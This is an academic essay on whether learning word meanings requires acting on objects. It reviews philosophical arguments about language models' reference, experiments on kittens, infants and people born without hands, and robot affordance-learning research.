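The argument depends heavily on the word "fully" in step 3. Text and film surely leave something out, such as the exact force at which a particular wet cup slips through one's fingers. But most people who know the word "cup" have never held that cup and couldn't state that force. For the argument to work, text and film must leave out something that every competent speaker needs, which is much harder to show by reasoning alone.

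### Needing the data and doing the acting

Even if step 3 is true, step 4 doesn't follow, because a learner who needs information about what actions do may not have to perform those actions to get it.

The waiters in a café carry every full cup with two hands and every empty cup with one. Ten of the fifty full cups spill, and the fifty empty cups have nothing in them to spill. Someone who watches a film of this sees spills on 20 per cent of the two-handed trips and on none of the one-handed trips, and may conclude that using two hands makes spills more likely. Watching more closely won't help much, because nobody in the film carries a full cup with one hand.

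Now suppose the waiters toss a coin before each trip to decide whether to use one hand or two. Full cups spill 40 per cent of the time in one hand and 20 per cent of the time in two, and other cups never spill. If half the cups in each group are full, spills occur on 20 per cent of the one-handed trips and 10 per cent of the two-handed ones, so two hands are safer. This is an intervention because the waiters deliberately set the grip by a coin toss, so it no longer depends on how full the cup is. But anyone who reads their record of tosses and spills can also learn that two hands are safer.

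A defender could object that reading the record requires knowing what "carry" and "spill" mean, and that the waiters learned this by carrying and spilling. That objection is fair for human readers but less convincing for machines. The network in a robot that handles cups works on numbers from the robot's camera, joints and force sensors. A second network could train on a recording of those numbers and of the commands the robot sent to its motors. Both networks would then have had the same signals, and a defender would need to explain why it matters that only one was connected to the arm.

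One possible answer is that whoever controls the arm decides what to try next. A handler who wonders how a half-full cup behaves can pick one up, while a recording may not include one. But a learner without hands could get much of this advantage by asking a waiter to try. Children differ from machines because nobody can play one child's sensations back to another. The move from step 3 to step 4 is therefore much more plausible for children, though they can still learn a lot by watching.

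### What makes a network's states about cups

Competence is only part of the issue, because a system might answer questions about cups well without any of its internal states referring to cups. Glenberg and Robertson use another of Putnam's arguments, which is that the relations among a system's symbols can match many different collections of things in the world, so those relations alone can't determine which things the symbols are about.

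Coelho Mollo and Millière say that two conditions determine whether an internal state represents something, and take both from existing theories of mental representation. The state must carry information about the thing, as smoke carries information about fire because fire causes it. And selection must have preserved the state because it carries that information. This second condition explains how a state can be wrong. Hearts have the function of pumping blood because pumping kept earlier animals with hearts alive, so a heart that doesn't pump is malfunctioning. Similarly, cells in the visual cortex have the function of detecting edges, and they misrepresent when they respond to an edge that isn't there. In their account, learning can give states functions just as evolution can.

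A language model gets its information about cups second-hand, from text by people who have used them. Coelho Mollo and Millière do not think this prevents its internal states from being about cups, since most people have never been near enriched uranium and can still think about it. For the history of selection, they rely mainly on preference tuning, a late stage of training in which people compare pairs of answers and the network becomes more likely to produce the sort they prefer. If people prefer true answers, training preserves the internal states that help produce them, and whether an answer is true depends on the world. Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest more tentatively that learning to predict text may be enough by itself in narrow domains such as board games.

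Cojocariu (2023), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*, objects that this stretches a theory designed for animals. A frog that strikes at shadows goes hungry, so flies had a part in selecting the frog's fly detector. A language model's states are kept because they produce answers that human judges like, so its connection to the world depends on theirs. The objection identifies a difference. If the judges wrongly believe that a certain cup is safe in an oven, tuning will favour the wrong answer, while anyone who put the cup in an oven would soon discover the mistake. But this doesn't show that the model's states refer to nothing, since people also pick up false beliefs about cups from one another, and those beliefs are still about cups.

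The condition about selection explains why Coelho Mollo and Millière don't think that having a body settles whether a system can refer. A language model connected to a robot gains no new ability to refer just because the robot moves. In the robot system SayCan, for example, a language model divides an instruction into simple steps for a separate controller, and the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, don't change. A vision-language-action model, by contrast, is a network that itself turns images and an instruction into robot movements. Its training shapes the network's states to produce movements that achieve something, so those states can gain functions connected with physical success.

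They say that none of this shows that a network understands anything. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) asks how much the achievement matters in that case. It matters to a philosopher who wants to know whether a network's states can be true or false of cups, but less to someone who wants to know whether the network can tell a cup that will hold water from one that won't.

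### A robot's knowledge, copied

Imagine a robot that spends a year in a kitchen. It grips, fills, tips and drops cups, and training adjusts its weights after each attempt. By the end it can fetch a cup when asked and say whether a cup is about to spill. Technicians then copy its weights into a machine that has a keyboard and a screen but will never have an arm. The copy answers any typed question about cups as the robot would have. Does the copy know what "cup" means?

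If acting on objects merely helps an agent learn what words mean, the copy poses no puzzle. The robot's year in the kitchen was a good way to arrive at those weights, and the copy received them without spending that year there.

If the claim is that learning is impossible without action, the answer depends on who has to act. If every knower must act for itself, the copy is a counterexample, unless one denies that it knows what the robot knows, and it's hard to see what would justify that when their answers are identical. A defender can instead say that somebody must have acted and that the knowledge must come from what they did. The copy meets this condition, but so, perhaps, does a network that has learned from recordings of the robot or from text by people who own cups. The claim would then no longer exclude the learners it was meant to exclude.

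The claim that action is part of meaning itself has at least three versions, which differ on who can mean something by a word. Some may hold that a speaker who means "cup" must have personally handled cups. The copy would then mean nothing by the word, although no typed question would reveal this. Others may require a present ability to act, which rules out the copy but also anyone who learned the word and then lost the use of both arms. On a third version, understanding "cup" consists in reusing the internal states that once guided one's hands. The copy still has those states, so a machine without a body could have an embodied grasp of the word.

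Coelho Mollo and Millière's account also supports counting the copy as grounded. They consider a network whose weights match those of a trained model by coincidence, and say that its states would refer to nothing because no learning had selected them. The copy's weights, by contrast, come from the learning that took place in the kitchen. They also say that a larger system built around a trained language model can inherit whatever grounding the model had, and it would be odd if weights lost their grounding by moving to another computer. So a copied network and a coincidental one could give the same answers to every question, though only the copied network's words would refer to cups.

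The robot's body does limit what the copy knows. If the technicians gave the copy an arm after all, with a gripper half the size of the robot's, it would reach for mugs it couldn't hold. It had learned what cups afford the robot in the kitchen, and it would need practice, or at least the measurements of its new gripper, to learn what they afford the copy.

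## Whether animals and people need to act in order to learn

In 1963 the psychologists Richard Held and Alan Hein tried to give two kittens the same view of a room while letting only one of them walk. Held's earlier experiments had given him reason to think that walking would matter. He had asked people to look through prisms that shifted everything to one side. People who moved a hand while watching it through the prism learned to correct for the shift, but people whose hand an experimenter moved for them did not. Likewise, people who walked about in prism goggles learned to correct for the shift, but people who rode in a wheelchair did not. Held proposed that the brain learns by relating the commands it sends to the muscles to the changes in sensation that follow, and someone riding in a wheelchair senses the changes without having sent the commands.

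### Kittens on a carousel

Held and Hein used ten pairs of kittens and kept most of them in the dark until the experiment began. Each pair spent three hours a day in a lit enclosure with a pivoting bar across it. One kitten wore a harness at one end of the bar and could walk. The other rode in a small box at the other end, which a mechanism moved to match the first kitten's movements. Both kittens therefore saw much the same scene moving past in much the same way.

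The experimenters then ran three tests. They lowered each kitten towards the edge of a table, because a kitten that sees normally stretches out its paws just before it gets there. They moved an object quickly towards the kitten's face to see whether it blinked. And they put it on the visual cliff that Eleanor Gibson and Richard Walk had built. The walking kittens eventually passed all three tests. At that stage the carried kittens did not stretch out their paws or blink, and on the cliff they stepped towards the deep side about as often as the shallow one. After two days of running freely in a lighted room, the carried kittens passed as well.

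Other laboratories had trouble repeating Held's results. Several found that people wearing prisms adapted just as well when somebody else moved them, and a few found adaptation with no movement. By the late 1970s most researchers had concluded that active movement helps people adapt but isn't essential.

Walk suspected that the carried kittens had not been paying attention. In 1988 he and his colleagues showed toy cars racing on a track to some kittens that couldn't walk around. Other kittens rode in a go-cart that they could start by lifting their heads to close a switch. The kittens that paid more attention to their surroundings later told the deep side of the cliff from the shallow side, while kittens with similar exposure to light but little to attend to did not. Held could have argued that the go-cart kittens supported his view, since they controlled their own travel. The kittens that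 watched the cars are harder for him to explain, because they controlled only where they looked.

In a later experiment, in 1970, Held, Hein and a colleague let kittens see with one eye while walking and with the other while being carried. The kittens passed the tests when using the first eye and failed when using the second. This result is harder to explain by dullness or fear, because a timid kitten should have failed with both eyes. But a kitten may pay less attention whenever it is carried, so the experiment doesn't rule out Walk's explanation.

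Whoever is right about attention, the walking kittens only moved around, since the enclosure held nothing to pick up or knock over. Taken at face value, the result separates the visitor to the kitchen from the viewer of films, but it doesn't show whether the handler learns more than the visitor. It also concerns how sight guides the legs. Hein and Held came a little closer to studying handling when they raised kittens that could not see their own paws. These kittens stretched their forelegs towards an approaching surface but couldn't aim them. This is evidence that an animal has to watch its limbs to learn to aim them, which is different from learning what the thing it reaches for can do.

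### Babies in sticky mittens

In 2002 the psychologist Amy Needham and her colleagues helped babies pick things up before they could reach for them successfully. They gave three- and four-month-olds Velcro-covered mittens and toys that stuck to the mittens when the babies swiped at them. The babies practised with their parents for about ten minutes a day over two weeks. Afterwards the trained babies made an average of seven reaches in four minutes, compared with five for untrained babies.

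The extra reaches could have come from seeing the toys more often or from a parent's encouragement. Klaus Libertus and Needham therefore added a group whose parents moved the toys about and touched them to the babies' hands. The babies with sticky mittens went from reaching and grasping 12 per cent of the time to 30 per cent, and the comparison group from 5 to 12 per cent. In *The sticky mittens paradigm*, a critical review of 17 studies, Van den Berg and Gredebäck (2020) point out that the mittens group was already reaching more than twice as much as the comparison group before training. A follow-up found that the children from the mittens group held a toy for longer at 15 months, but they may have been more inclined to reach from the start. Several later papers reused the same comparison groups, so there are fewer independent results than publications.

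Another team compared sticky and non-sticky mittens in *Assessing the Impact of Movement Consequences on the Development of Early Reaching*. Babies in both kinds improved over two weeks, but only those in the non-sticky mittens ended up reaching for toys they were looking at significantly more than untrained babies did. Needham's group suggested that the babies in sticky mittens were put off reaching by prickly Velcro on their bare fingers. In reply, *Bare fingers but no obvious influence of prickly velcro* reports no link between finger contact and poor reaching.

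The best test so far is *A Pre-registered sticky mittens study* (2022), by van den Berg, Libertus and colleagues, who published their plan before collecting data. They randomly assigned 96 Swedish three-month-olds to sticky mittens, to watching a parent move the blocks, or to no training. All three groups improved over the two weeks, and the average number of trials on which babies reached for a toy rose from about 2.5 out of eight to about four. The mittens made no difference to this or to any of the detailed measurements of hand movement. Parents in the mittens group managed about 90 minutes of training on average, instead of the planned ten minutes a day for two weeks, but excluding babies who had trained for less than an hour didn't change the outcome. *Scaffolded reaching can encourage motor development* (Libertus, 2020) had argued that earlier results, taken together, still suggested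 some benefit. The Swedish result makes that harder to maintain.

### What the mittens teach

The mittens do seem to affect how babies see other people's actions. Sommerville, Woodward and Needham (2005), in *Action experience alters 3-month-old infants' perception of others' actions*, tested 30 babies. Each baby watched an actor in a mitten reach repeatedly for one of two toys, a ball or a bear, until the baby's looking time had halved. The experimenters then swapped the toys' positions. On some trials the actor reached to the old place and so grasped a different toy, and on others she reached to a new place for the same toy. Babies tend to look longer at what seems new to them. Of the 15 who had first played with sticky mittens for 200 seconds, 11 looked longer when the actor chose a different toy. Only 4 of the 15 who hadn't yet worn the mittens did so.

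Among the babies who had played first, those who spent more time looking at a toy while touching it showed the effect more strongly. The correlation was 0.57, compared with 0.18 for time spent only looking. These figures are rough because there were so few babies, but they suggest that handling the toys mattered, not just seeing them. Gerson and Woodward tested this more directly in *Learning from their own actions*. They gave 30 babies practice with the mittens and let another 30 watch, and only practice had the effect. Van den Berg and Gredebäck count six independent studies in which mittens changed how babies perceived other people's actions, and they consider this evidence much steadier than the evidence on reaching.

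If practice at reaching is what helps, it is odd that the sticky-mittens game reliably affects babies' perception of reaching when its effects on their own reaching are doubtful. The learning is also very narrow. Liu and colleagues (2019) note that trained babies attribute goals to another person only if she wears the same mittens and touches the same toys that the babies used. In another experiment, babies of four and a half months who had worn sticky mittens could tell when one ball made another move by bumping into it, while babies who had worn ordinary mittens couldn't. But the babies who had worn sticky mittens didn't carry this over to new situations either.

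Woo, Liu and Spelke (2023) offer a different explanation in *Infants rationally infer the goals of other people's reaches*. The baby may learn from the mittens that touching an object makes something happen to it, and then look for the same connection when somebody else reaches. The researchers also suspect that three-month-olds are unsure whether people reach for things or for places. An actor who always reaches for the bear on the left might want the bear, or whatever is on the left.

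The researchers used videos to try to show babies whether an actor wanted a particular toy or a particular place. They ran five experiments with 117 babies in total. In the first, the actor always reached for the same toy in the same place, and both toys changed colour when she touched it. After the toys swapped places, 20 babies looked for an average of 22.0 seconds at each kind of reach, so they showed no preference for either interpretation. In later experiments, some babies saw the actor reach for the same toy wherever it was, and they expected her to want the toy. Others saw her reach to the same place whatever was there, and they expected her to want the place. None of the babies could reach for things yet. When the actor's movements were passive, babies of the same age showed no sign of drawing these conclusions.

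So a baby doesn't need to have reached for anything to work out what someone else is reaching for. Other people's actions can provide the evidence, as the waiters' coin tosses did, as long as what she sees rules out the alternatives. Handling objects may still be a good way to get that evidence. Van den Berg and Gredebäck cite a combined analysis in which babies with mittens training showed a larger effect than untrained babies when judging whether a reach was efficient. Older babies also benefit from practice. Chung, Filippi and Woodward (2024), in *Infant action understanding*, trained nine-month-olds to use a tool and found that this improved their understanding of other people's actions, especially among those who started with poorer skills.

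Ní Choisdealbha and Meltzoff (2026), in *Exploring infant action processing*, accept both that motor experience changes how babies perceive actions and that babies register the outcomes of actions they can't perform. None of the mittens experiments involved learning a word. At most, they bear on an earlier step, since a child who can tell which toy someone is reaching for has a better chance of guessing which toy that person is talking about.

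### Toddlers holding toys

*Affordance Compatibility Effect for Word Learning in Virtual Reality* (Gordon, Shea and colleagues, 2019) describes a study by Chen Yu, Linda Smith and Alfredo Pereira in which 18-month-olds heard names for new objects. The longer a child held an object while hearing its name, the more likely she was to learn the name. The proportion of time the object was in her field of view also predicted learning.

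This correlation has several possible explanations. The child may have learned the name because she could feel what she was holding. But a toy in a toddler's hands is also close to her eyes and hides other toys that the speaker might have meant. A well-aimed camera could give a viewer the same visual advantage, and a neural network can learn some words from a child's head-camera video without holding anything. Or a child's interest in a toy may lead her both to pick it up and to remember its name. The studies mentioned by van den Berg and colleagues, which connect advanced motor skills with better language learning, also have more than one possible explanation. A baby who sits up early has her hands free, but she may also be developing quickly in other ways, and parents talk differently to a child who brings them things.

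An experimenter can avoid some of these problems by deciding what the child does. In *Action Alters Shape Categories* (2005), Linda Smith taught two-year-olds a name for a new object and had them move it either up and down or from side to side. Those who had moved it up and down were then more willing to apply the name to objects stretched vertically, and those who had moved it sideways preferred objects stretched horizontally. Since Smith chose the movement, the children's interests can't explain the difference. What a child does with an object can therefore influence which other things she thinks its name covers. Of these results, this one is the most relevant to the claim about meaning, because it concerns which things a word applies to and not just how quickly children learn it.

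Children can learn an object's name without moving the object, as they do with "moon" and "lorry". Handling an object may also help them learn its shape before they learn a word for it. Van den Berg and Gredebäck mention that six-month-olds became better at mentally rotating an object after handling it, but not after watching someone else handle it. A learner who knows what a cup looks like upside down should find it easier to recognise one in a washing-up bowl, so handling may help word learning partly through what the learner sees.

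### Adults learning new names

Adults who learn made-up names for made-up objects know nothing about the objects beforehand and can follow instructions, so it is easier to test whether an object's name stays linked to the way they handled it. Gordon and colleagues did this in virtual reality with six potion bottles standing on either side of a cauldron. Each bottle had a handle on the side facing away from the cauldron, so participants could pick it up with only one hand. A voice asked for an ingredient by name, and the cauldron exploded if the participant poured in the wrong potion. Most of the 27 participants learned the six names in 10 to 25 minutes.

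Next they heard a potion's name and saw a patch of colour. They pulled a trigger with one hand if the colour matched the named potion and with the other hand if it didn't. The task didn't require them to remember how they had held the bottle, but they answered "match" slightly faster with the hand that had poured the potion, by an average of 29 milliseconds for the right hand and 16 for the left. The difference for each hand varied too much to be convincing on its own, but the overall pattern was statistically reliable.

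Another 27 people learned the names without touching anything. They said the number above the bottle they wanted and watched a virtual hand pour it. They showed the effect too, though it was smaller and appeared only for the right hand. Gordon and colleagues say the experiment was somewhat underpowered and recommend checking the result in a larger one. The participants chose which potion the hand would pour, so this isn't quite passive observation.

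A third experiment, with 43 people, separated the effect of the hand from that of the side of the room, for instance by having people reach across their bodies. The hand mattered more than the side.

The effect may come from a memory of how the bottle looked rather than from the hand. Someone who hears the name might remember a bottle with its handle on the right and so answer faster on the right. People respond faster when a picture of a mug has its handle on the same side as their answering hand, and Gordon and colleagues can't rule out that something similar happened here.

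Another limitation is that the people who only watched also learned the names. In the test they gave a wrong answer on 5.2 per cent of trials and no answer on 5.5 per cent, compared with 3.9 and 7.4 per cent among those who had poured the potions. The watchers had half a second longer to respond, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but they don't suggest that watching left anyone unable to learn the words. Those who poured also gained a slight readiness to use one hand. It would be strange to call that part of what the potion's name means, since the names would still have picked out the same potions if the whole group had swapped hands halfway through.

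### People who have never used their hands

The neuropsychologist Gilles Vannuscorps and his colleagues have tested several people born without hands. If people had to use their hands to understand words and actions involving hands, these people would have obvious gaps. *When does action comprehension need motor involvement?* (2013) describes one man, D.C., who was born without upper limbs. He recognised hand actions, such as throwing, in ordinary videos and photographs as quickly and accurately as other people did. He had trouble only when the film reduced the actor to a few moving points of light.

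Vannuscorps and Alfonso Caramazza tested more people with missing or severely shortened arms in *Typical action perception and interpretation without motor simulation* (2016). In eight experiments, these participants predicted, understood and remembered arm and hand movements as well as other people did, with some variation between individuals. They also made the same slight mistake as other people, seeing a moving arm a little further along its path than it really was, but only when an arm could comfortably move that way. Researchers had treated this mistake as a sign that observers simulate the movement with their own motor system. People born without arms presumably learned what arms can do by watching other people use theirs.

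These results are strong evidence that people can understand an action without being able to do it with the body part most people use. They don't show that people can do without interacting with objects, because many people born without arms drink from cups, write and cook with their feet or mouths. A cup affords lifting to them too, by different means, and someone who learned what "heavy" means by lifting things with her feet has met the requirement to act.

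Studying children with severe weakness in all their muscles would come closer to a real test. Type II spinal muscular atrophy is an inherited disease that weakens children's muscles from infancy, and without treatment they never learn to walk. In *Toddling into language* (2002), Jechil Sieratzki and Bencie Woll found that the language of children with the disease was, if anything, ahead of their age. This counts against the view that children must walk to learn to talk. It is weaker evidence about handling objects, because many of these children can sit and hold light things. Cerebral palsy often restricts handling more severely, but the brain injury behind it may also affect language directly, so we couldn't tell which of the two had caused a small vocabulary.

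Even a child who can hardly move usually does something that has effects. She cries and somebody comes, or she looks at a toy and somebody shakes it for her. Once she can ask for things, she can tell other people what to do with objects. So no one has shown that a human being can learn language without ever acting on the world, and it is hard to see how anyone could. The cases show that people can learn language while handling objects far less than most children do, and that other people can supply much of what they would have learned from handling them, as they do for blind speakers learning "see" and "look".

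### Motor activity in people who already understand

The remaining evidence comes from adults who learned their words long ago. In 2002 Glenberg and Kaschak asked people to judge whether sentences made sense, and to answer by moving a hand towards or away from the body. A sentence such as "She closed the drawer" implies a movement away from the body. People answered faster when their hand moved in the direction the sentence implied. This became known as the action-sentence compatibility effect, and many writers took it as a sign that people understand a sentence partly by preparing to do what it describes.

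Twenty years later, Richard Morey and a large group of colleagues, including Glenberg and Kaschak, tried to repeat one version of the experiment in 18 laboratories, following a plan published in advance. *A pre-registered, multi-lab non-replication of the action-sentence compatibility effect* (2022) reports that none of the laboratories found a reliable effect and that the combined estimate was practically zero. Other versions of the task may give different results, but this one is no longer good evidence for any claim about meaning. The result also gives some reason for caution about the potion experiments, because Gordon and colleagues modelled their final test on the same effect and measured similarly small differences in speed.

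Evidence from the brain doesn't depend on that task. The motor activity that accompanies reading a word like "kick" can begin within about 200 milliseconds. Gordon and colleagues also mention two experiments that used magnetic pulses to stimulate the motor cortex. In one, a single pulse to the area for the arm or leg made people respond faster to words for actions with that limb. In the other, repeated pulses slowed responses to action words but not to abstract words, which suggests that the motor system contributes to processing action words.

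Bordoloi, Gupta and Hazarika (2025), in *Influence of Object Affordance on Action Language Understanding*, argue that premotor areas drive the understanding of action language. They recorded electrical activity from the scalps of 18 adults who read phrases such as "To Drink with a Cup", sometimes with a video of the action. They then compared 35 models of how four brain regions might influence one another. In the model that fitted best, activity ran from a premotor region to regions involved in meaning. But this method can only identify the best of the models compared. All the phrases described actions, so the study can't show whether the pattern is specific to action language. The researchers also didn't disrupt the premotor region to test whether understanding suffered.

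In *A critical look at the embodied cognition hypothesis* (2008), Bradford Mahon and Caramazza argue that findings of motor activity alone can't settle the question. Pavlov's dogs salivated when they heard the bell because they connected it with food, but nobody thinks that salivating helped them recognise the bell. In the same way, a person may understand "kick" first, and activity may then spread to the brain areas that control her leg because the concept is connected with the skill. The speed of the response doesn't rule this out, since activity can pass from one part of the brain to another in much less than 200 milliseconds.

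Experiments with magnetic pulses are a better objection to Mahon and Caramazza than brain scans are, because an after-effect of understanding shouldn't influence how quickly a person understands. Mahon and Caramazza can answer that two connected systems may speed each other up or slow each other down without either being part of the other, just as humming a tune may slow a person adding up a bill without being part of arithmetic. Whether losing a motor skill means losing the word matters more, and they have good evidence that it doesn't. Some people with brain damage can no longer use a hammer properly but can still name it and say what it is for. Vannuscorps and colleagues followed a man with a degenerative disease whose ability to carry out actions steadily worsened while his understanding of action words and concepts stayed intact.

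A defender of the motor view might reply that such patients have lost only the fine control of movement and still know, more generally, what hammering involves. That may be right, but the more general this knowledge is, the less it has to do with the motor system and the more it resembles what Mahon and Caramazza mean by a concept. They do think that sensory and motor information enriches a concept each time a person uses it, so a person who lost all such information would keep the concept, but in an impoverished form.

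### How far the evidence goes

The claim that action helps learning has the strongest support. Smith's study of two-year-olds is the clearest evidence that it helps with learning words, because she controlled what the children did with the objects. The mitten research supports the claim for perceiving other people's goals but, on present evidence, not for reaching itself. The kitten research supports it for guiding movement by sight. The correlations between holding toys and learning their names are consistent with the claim but could have other causes.

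For the particular abilities that people have tested, learning doesn't require action. Three-month-olds worked out the goals of reaches they couldn't make, and people without arms understand throwing. None of this rules out the more general claim that a learner must have acted on something at some time, because every baby and kitten in these experiments had already done so.

The magnetic stimulation experiments are the strongest evidence for the claim that action is part of meaning, but they are also compatible with Mahon and Caramazza's view that movement merely influences understanding. The man who lost the ability to perform actions but kept his words for them is evidence against the version of the claim that requires a present ability to act. However, he had used his hands for most of his life, so we can't tell from his case whether someone who had never used their hands would have the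 same concepts.

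## How robots learn affordances from the effects of their actions

Unlike a baby or a kitten, a robot starts with no history of acting, and engineers can log every movement it makes and what happens next. In 2003 Paul Fitzpatrick and colleagues had a robot arm apply four actions to four objects, several times each. They proposed that a robot can learn what it can do with an object only by acting on it and watching what changes. Their robot learned that a bottle rolls at right angles to its long axis, while a toy car rolls in the direction of its long axis. But as Şahin, Çakmak and colleagues (2007) point out in *To afford or not to afford*, the robot did not connect what it learned with how the objects looked, so it could not apply it to a new object.

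### Object, behaviour and effect

Şahin's group wanted a definition of affordances that a robot could use to decide what to do. They write an affordance as

(effect, (entity, behaviour))

The entity is usually an object, represented by the robot's sensor readings of it. The behaviour is a routine the robot can carry out, such as lifting with the right hand, and the effect is the change in its sensor readings afterwards. *Learning Adjectives and Nouns from Affordances on the iCub Humanoid Robot* (Yürüten, Uyanık and colleagues, 2012) flattens this into a triple of object, behaviour and effect, such as (cup, lift, lifted).

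A robot must group the results of several trials before it has an affordance in this sense and can make predictions. If it lifts a black can with its right hand, it learns only about that can and that hand. If blue cans rise too, it can ignore colour, and if the left hand also works, it can ignore which hand it uses. It can even group walking along a road with swimming across a river, since both get it to the other side. But it must first recognise two effects as the same, even though lifting a blue can makes a blue blob rise in the camera image and lifting a red can makes a red one rise. Şahin and colleagues call this a chicken-and-egg problem and do not solve it.

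Gibson thought an animal perceives what a thing affords without consulting memory. Şahin and colleagues instead treat an affordance as a relation that the robot acquires and stores. They see no conflict, because in their view Gibson objected to a general model of the world from which an animal infers what it can do, and their robot stores only relations between what it senses, what it does and what follows. This reading of Gibson is generous, since a robot that uses stored results to judge whether a can is liftable is doing something close to the inference that Fodor and Pylyshyn thought unavoidable. It would also be clearer to say that the robot stores *knowledge* of an affordance, because the can was liftable before the robot found out.

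They say a robot may acquire the relation through learning, evolution or its designers' trial and error, so their definition does not require the robot to have learned by acting. A robot whose engineers had programmed in the right relations would also meet it.

In their own experiments, a mobile robot had to get past balls, boxes and cylinders. It could roll a ball out of its way, but a box would stop it. The robot scanned the scene, made one of seven ready-made movements and recorded whether it got through. After 2,000 random scenes, it predicted the outcome correctly about 95 per cent of the time in 1,000 new ones. The work was done mostly in simulation and later checked on the real robot. Each scan produced 35,100 numbers, of which only about 1 per cent turned out to matter. This resembles what Eleanor Gibson called differentiation, in which a learner finds the few features that count.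 Like Warren's climbers, the robot also made judgements that fitted its body. The narrowest gap it judged passable depended on its width, although it had no internal measure of gaps or widths.

In another experiment, the robot practised only with cylinders lying on their sides at various angles. It then judged boxes and upright cylinders correctly every time, and balls 83 per cent of the time, though it had never encountered any of them before.

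### The learning loop

Robots of this kind usually learn in a loop:

1. The robot records an object's features, such as its size and shape.
2. It acts on the object, for example by pushing it.
3. It records the features again and subtracts the earlier values from the later ones. The difference is the effect.
4. It groups similar effects into categories such as "moved left" or "no change", or a person labels them.
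5. It fits a model that predicts the category of effect from the object's features and the action.
6. It runs the model backwards, to choose an action that will produce a desired effect or to infer what an object is like from what happened to it.

*A computational model of object affordances* (Montesano, Lopes and colleagues, 2010) uses a Bayesian network for the last two steps. A Bayesian network is a set of variables joined by arrows. Each variable has a table giving the probability of each of its values for every combination of values of the variables that point to it. Anyone who knows the values of some variables can use the tables to calculate the probabilities of the others.

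Here is an example with invented numbers. A robot pushes round objects 20 times, and they roll 18 times. It pushes boxes 20 times, and they roll 3 times. It therefore estimates that a push makes a round object roll with probability 0.9 and a box with probability 0.15. Now it pushes an object that it cannot see clearly and considers equally likely to be round or a box. The object rolls. By Bayes' rule,

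P(round | rolls) = (0.9 × 0.5) / (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.15 × 0.5) ≈ 0.86

If the object rolls again on a second push, the probability that it is round rises to about 0.97, assuming the two outcomes are independent given its shape. These figures depend heavily on the starting probability. If only one object in ten is round, the first roll raises the probability from 0.1 to just 0.4.

The robot can use the same estimates to choose what to do. If its goal is to make something roll and it can reach one object of each shape, it should push the round one. If grasping makes round objects roll in only 2 of 20 attempts, it should push rather than grasp.

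Montesano and colleagues say that a robot can learn an object's features by observing it but has to interact with it to learn about effects. This is true if the robot is alone in a room where nothing else moves. But a second robot could learn about the same effects by watching the first one push objects and counting how often they roll.

### Adding words to the model

In *Language bootstrapping*, Salvi, Montesano and colleagues (2012) added spoken words to a network of this kind. Their robot, Baltazar, was a humanoid torso with a head and one arm, and it could grasp, tap and touch objects. Its software sorted objects into four colours, three sizes and two shapes (sphere and box). It described effects by the speeds of the object and the hand, their relative speed, and how long they stayed in contact.

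The researchers added words later, using data from 254 earlier trials. A program wrote five descriptions of each trial, such as "The robot touches the yellow box and the box is moving." Two people read the descriptions aloud, producing 1,270 recordings with a vocabulary of 49 words. A speech recogniser turned each recording into an unordered set of words. It missed a word about once every 1.2 utterances and added a wrong one about once every 1.3.

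In the extended network, each word is a variable that is either present in a description or absent from it. If *X* stands for everything the robot recorded in a trial (action, features and effects) and *W* for the words of the description, then

P(*X*, *W*) = P(*X*) × ∏ P(*wᵢ* | *Xᵢ*)

where *Xᵢ* is the part of the trial on which word *wᵢ* depends. The product multiplies together the probabilities of all the words being present or absent. A search algorithm decided which part that was for each word by looking for the links that best fitted the data.

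In this model, a word's meaning is the set of conditions that make people more or less likely to say it. When the network learned from accurate transcripts, "yellow" depended on colour and "ball" on shape. But "grasps" depended on the speed of the hand, because in these trials the hand moved fast only when Baltazar was grasping something. "Robot" and "just" depended on none of the network's variables, since none represented the robot itself or time.

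Surprisingly, "but" depended on the same variables as "falls". The program had written "but" when an action failed, and grasping failed most often. The network had learned when these descriptions contained "but", which is much less than learning what it means. Anyone who knows the meaning can also use the word about the weather or a friend's cooking. "Grasps" has the same problem, since a robot that learned to grasp slowly would no longer fit the word as the network had learned it.

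Salvi and colleagues tested the network on 54 instructions, many of them incomplete. To follow "Rise the ball", for instance, the network had to infer that grasping makes things rise. The instruction "Roll the small cube" was impossible to carry out. Five people judged which actions and objects would satisfy each instruction. The network's best answer was acceptable for 94 per cent of the instructions after training on transcripts, and for 81 per cent after training on the speech recogniser's output. A simpler network, which linked each word to a single variable and ignored how actions, objects and effects were related, scored 71 and 70 per cent.

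Knowing what actions do to objects therefore helped in interpreting instructions. The experiment doesn't show that Baltazar had to gather this knowledge itself, because both networks learned from the same trials. The learner's task was also easier than a child's. The program built its descriptions from the robot's own data, so nearly every word for an object, action or effect corresponded to something the robot already measured.

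Yürüten's group compared learning words from affordances with learning them from appearance. Their robot, a child-sized humanoid called iCub, pushed, pulled and tried to grasp 35 objects, and people labelled the effects. One set of classifiers learned to predict a word directly from an object's shape and size. Another used the same features to predict what each of the robot's six behaviours would do to the object, then used those predictions to choose a word. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

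| Words | From predicted effects | From appearance |
|---|---|---|
| edgy or round | 87 | 89 |
| short or tall | 93 | 89 |
| thin or thick | 95 | 91 |
| ball, box, cup or cylinder | 87.5 | 94 |

Predicted effects helped with two of the three pairs of adjectives. Tall objects tended to topple when the robot pushed them and short ones tended to slide, so "tall" is a natural word to learn from effects. Appearance worked better for the nouns, including "cup". This is some evidence, though not strong evidence, against the view that affordances are the best way to learn the names of objects. The robot never filled a cup or drank from one, and none of its six behaviours would clearly distinguish a cup from a solid cylinder of the same size. A robot that could pour might have got a different result.

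### Finding things to act on

Baltazar had objects placed in front of it, whereas a robot in an unfamiliar kitchen would first have to find something to act on. In *Learning Affordance Landscapes for Interaction Exploration in 3D Environments*, Nagarajan and Grauman (2020) trained a simulated agent to do this. It could walk and look around, and it could try to take, put, open, close, switch on, switch off or slice whatever was in the centre of its view. The simulator's only feedback was whether each attempt had worked. The agent earned one point for its first success with each combination of action and object, and nothing for repeating it.

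As it explored, the agent also trained a network to mark the places in its camera image where each action was likely to succeed. When it opened a cupboard, for example, its software stored the location and labelled everything within 20 cm as openable. It added this label to every image in which the place was visible, including images taken before the agent reached the cupboard. Failed attempts produced negative labels in the same way. The agent used the network's predictions to choose what to try next, so opening one cupboard by its handle made it more likely to try other handles.

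In kitchens it had never visited, the agent completed 22 per cent of the possible interactions, compared with 17 per cent for the best rival method. The rival was rewarded for approaching and looking at new objects, and then tried every action in turn. About 8 per cent of the new agent's attempts succeeded, compared with about 4 per cent of the rival's. Neither learned to slice anything, because an agent has to pick up a knife first and rarely did so by chance.

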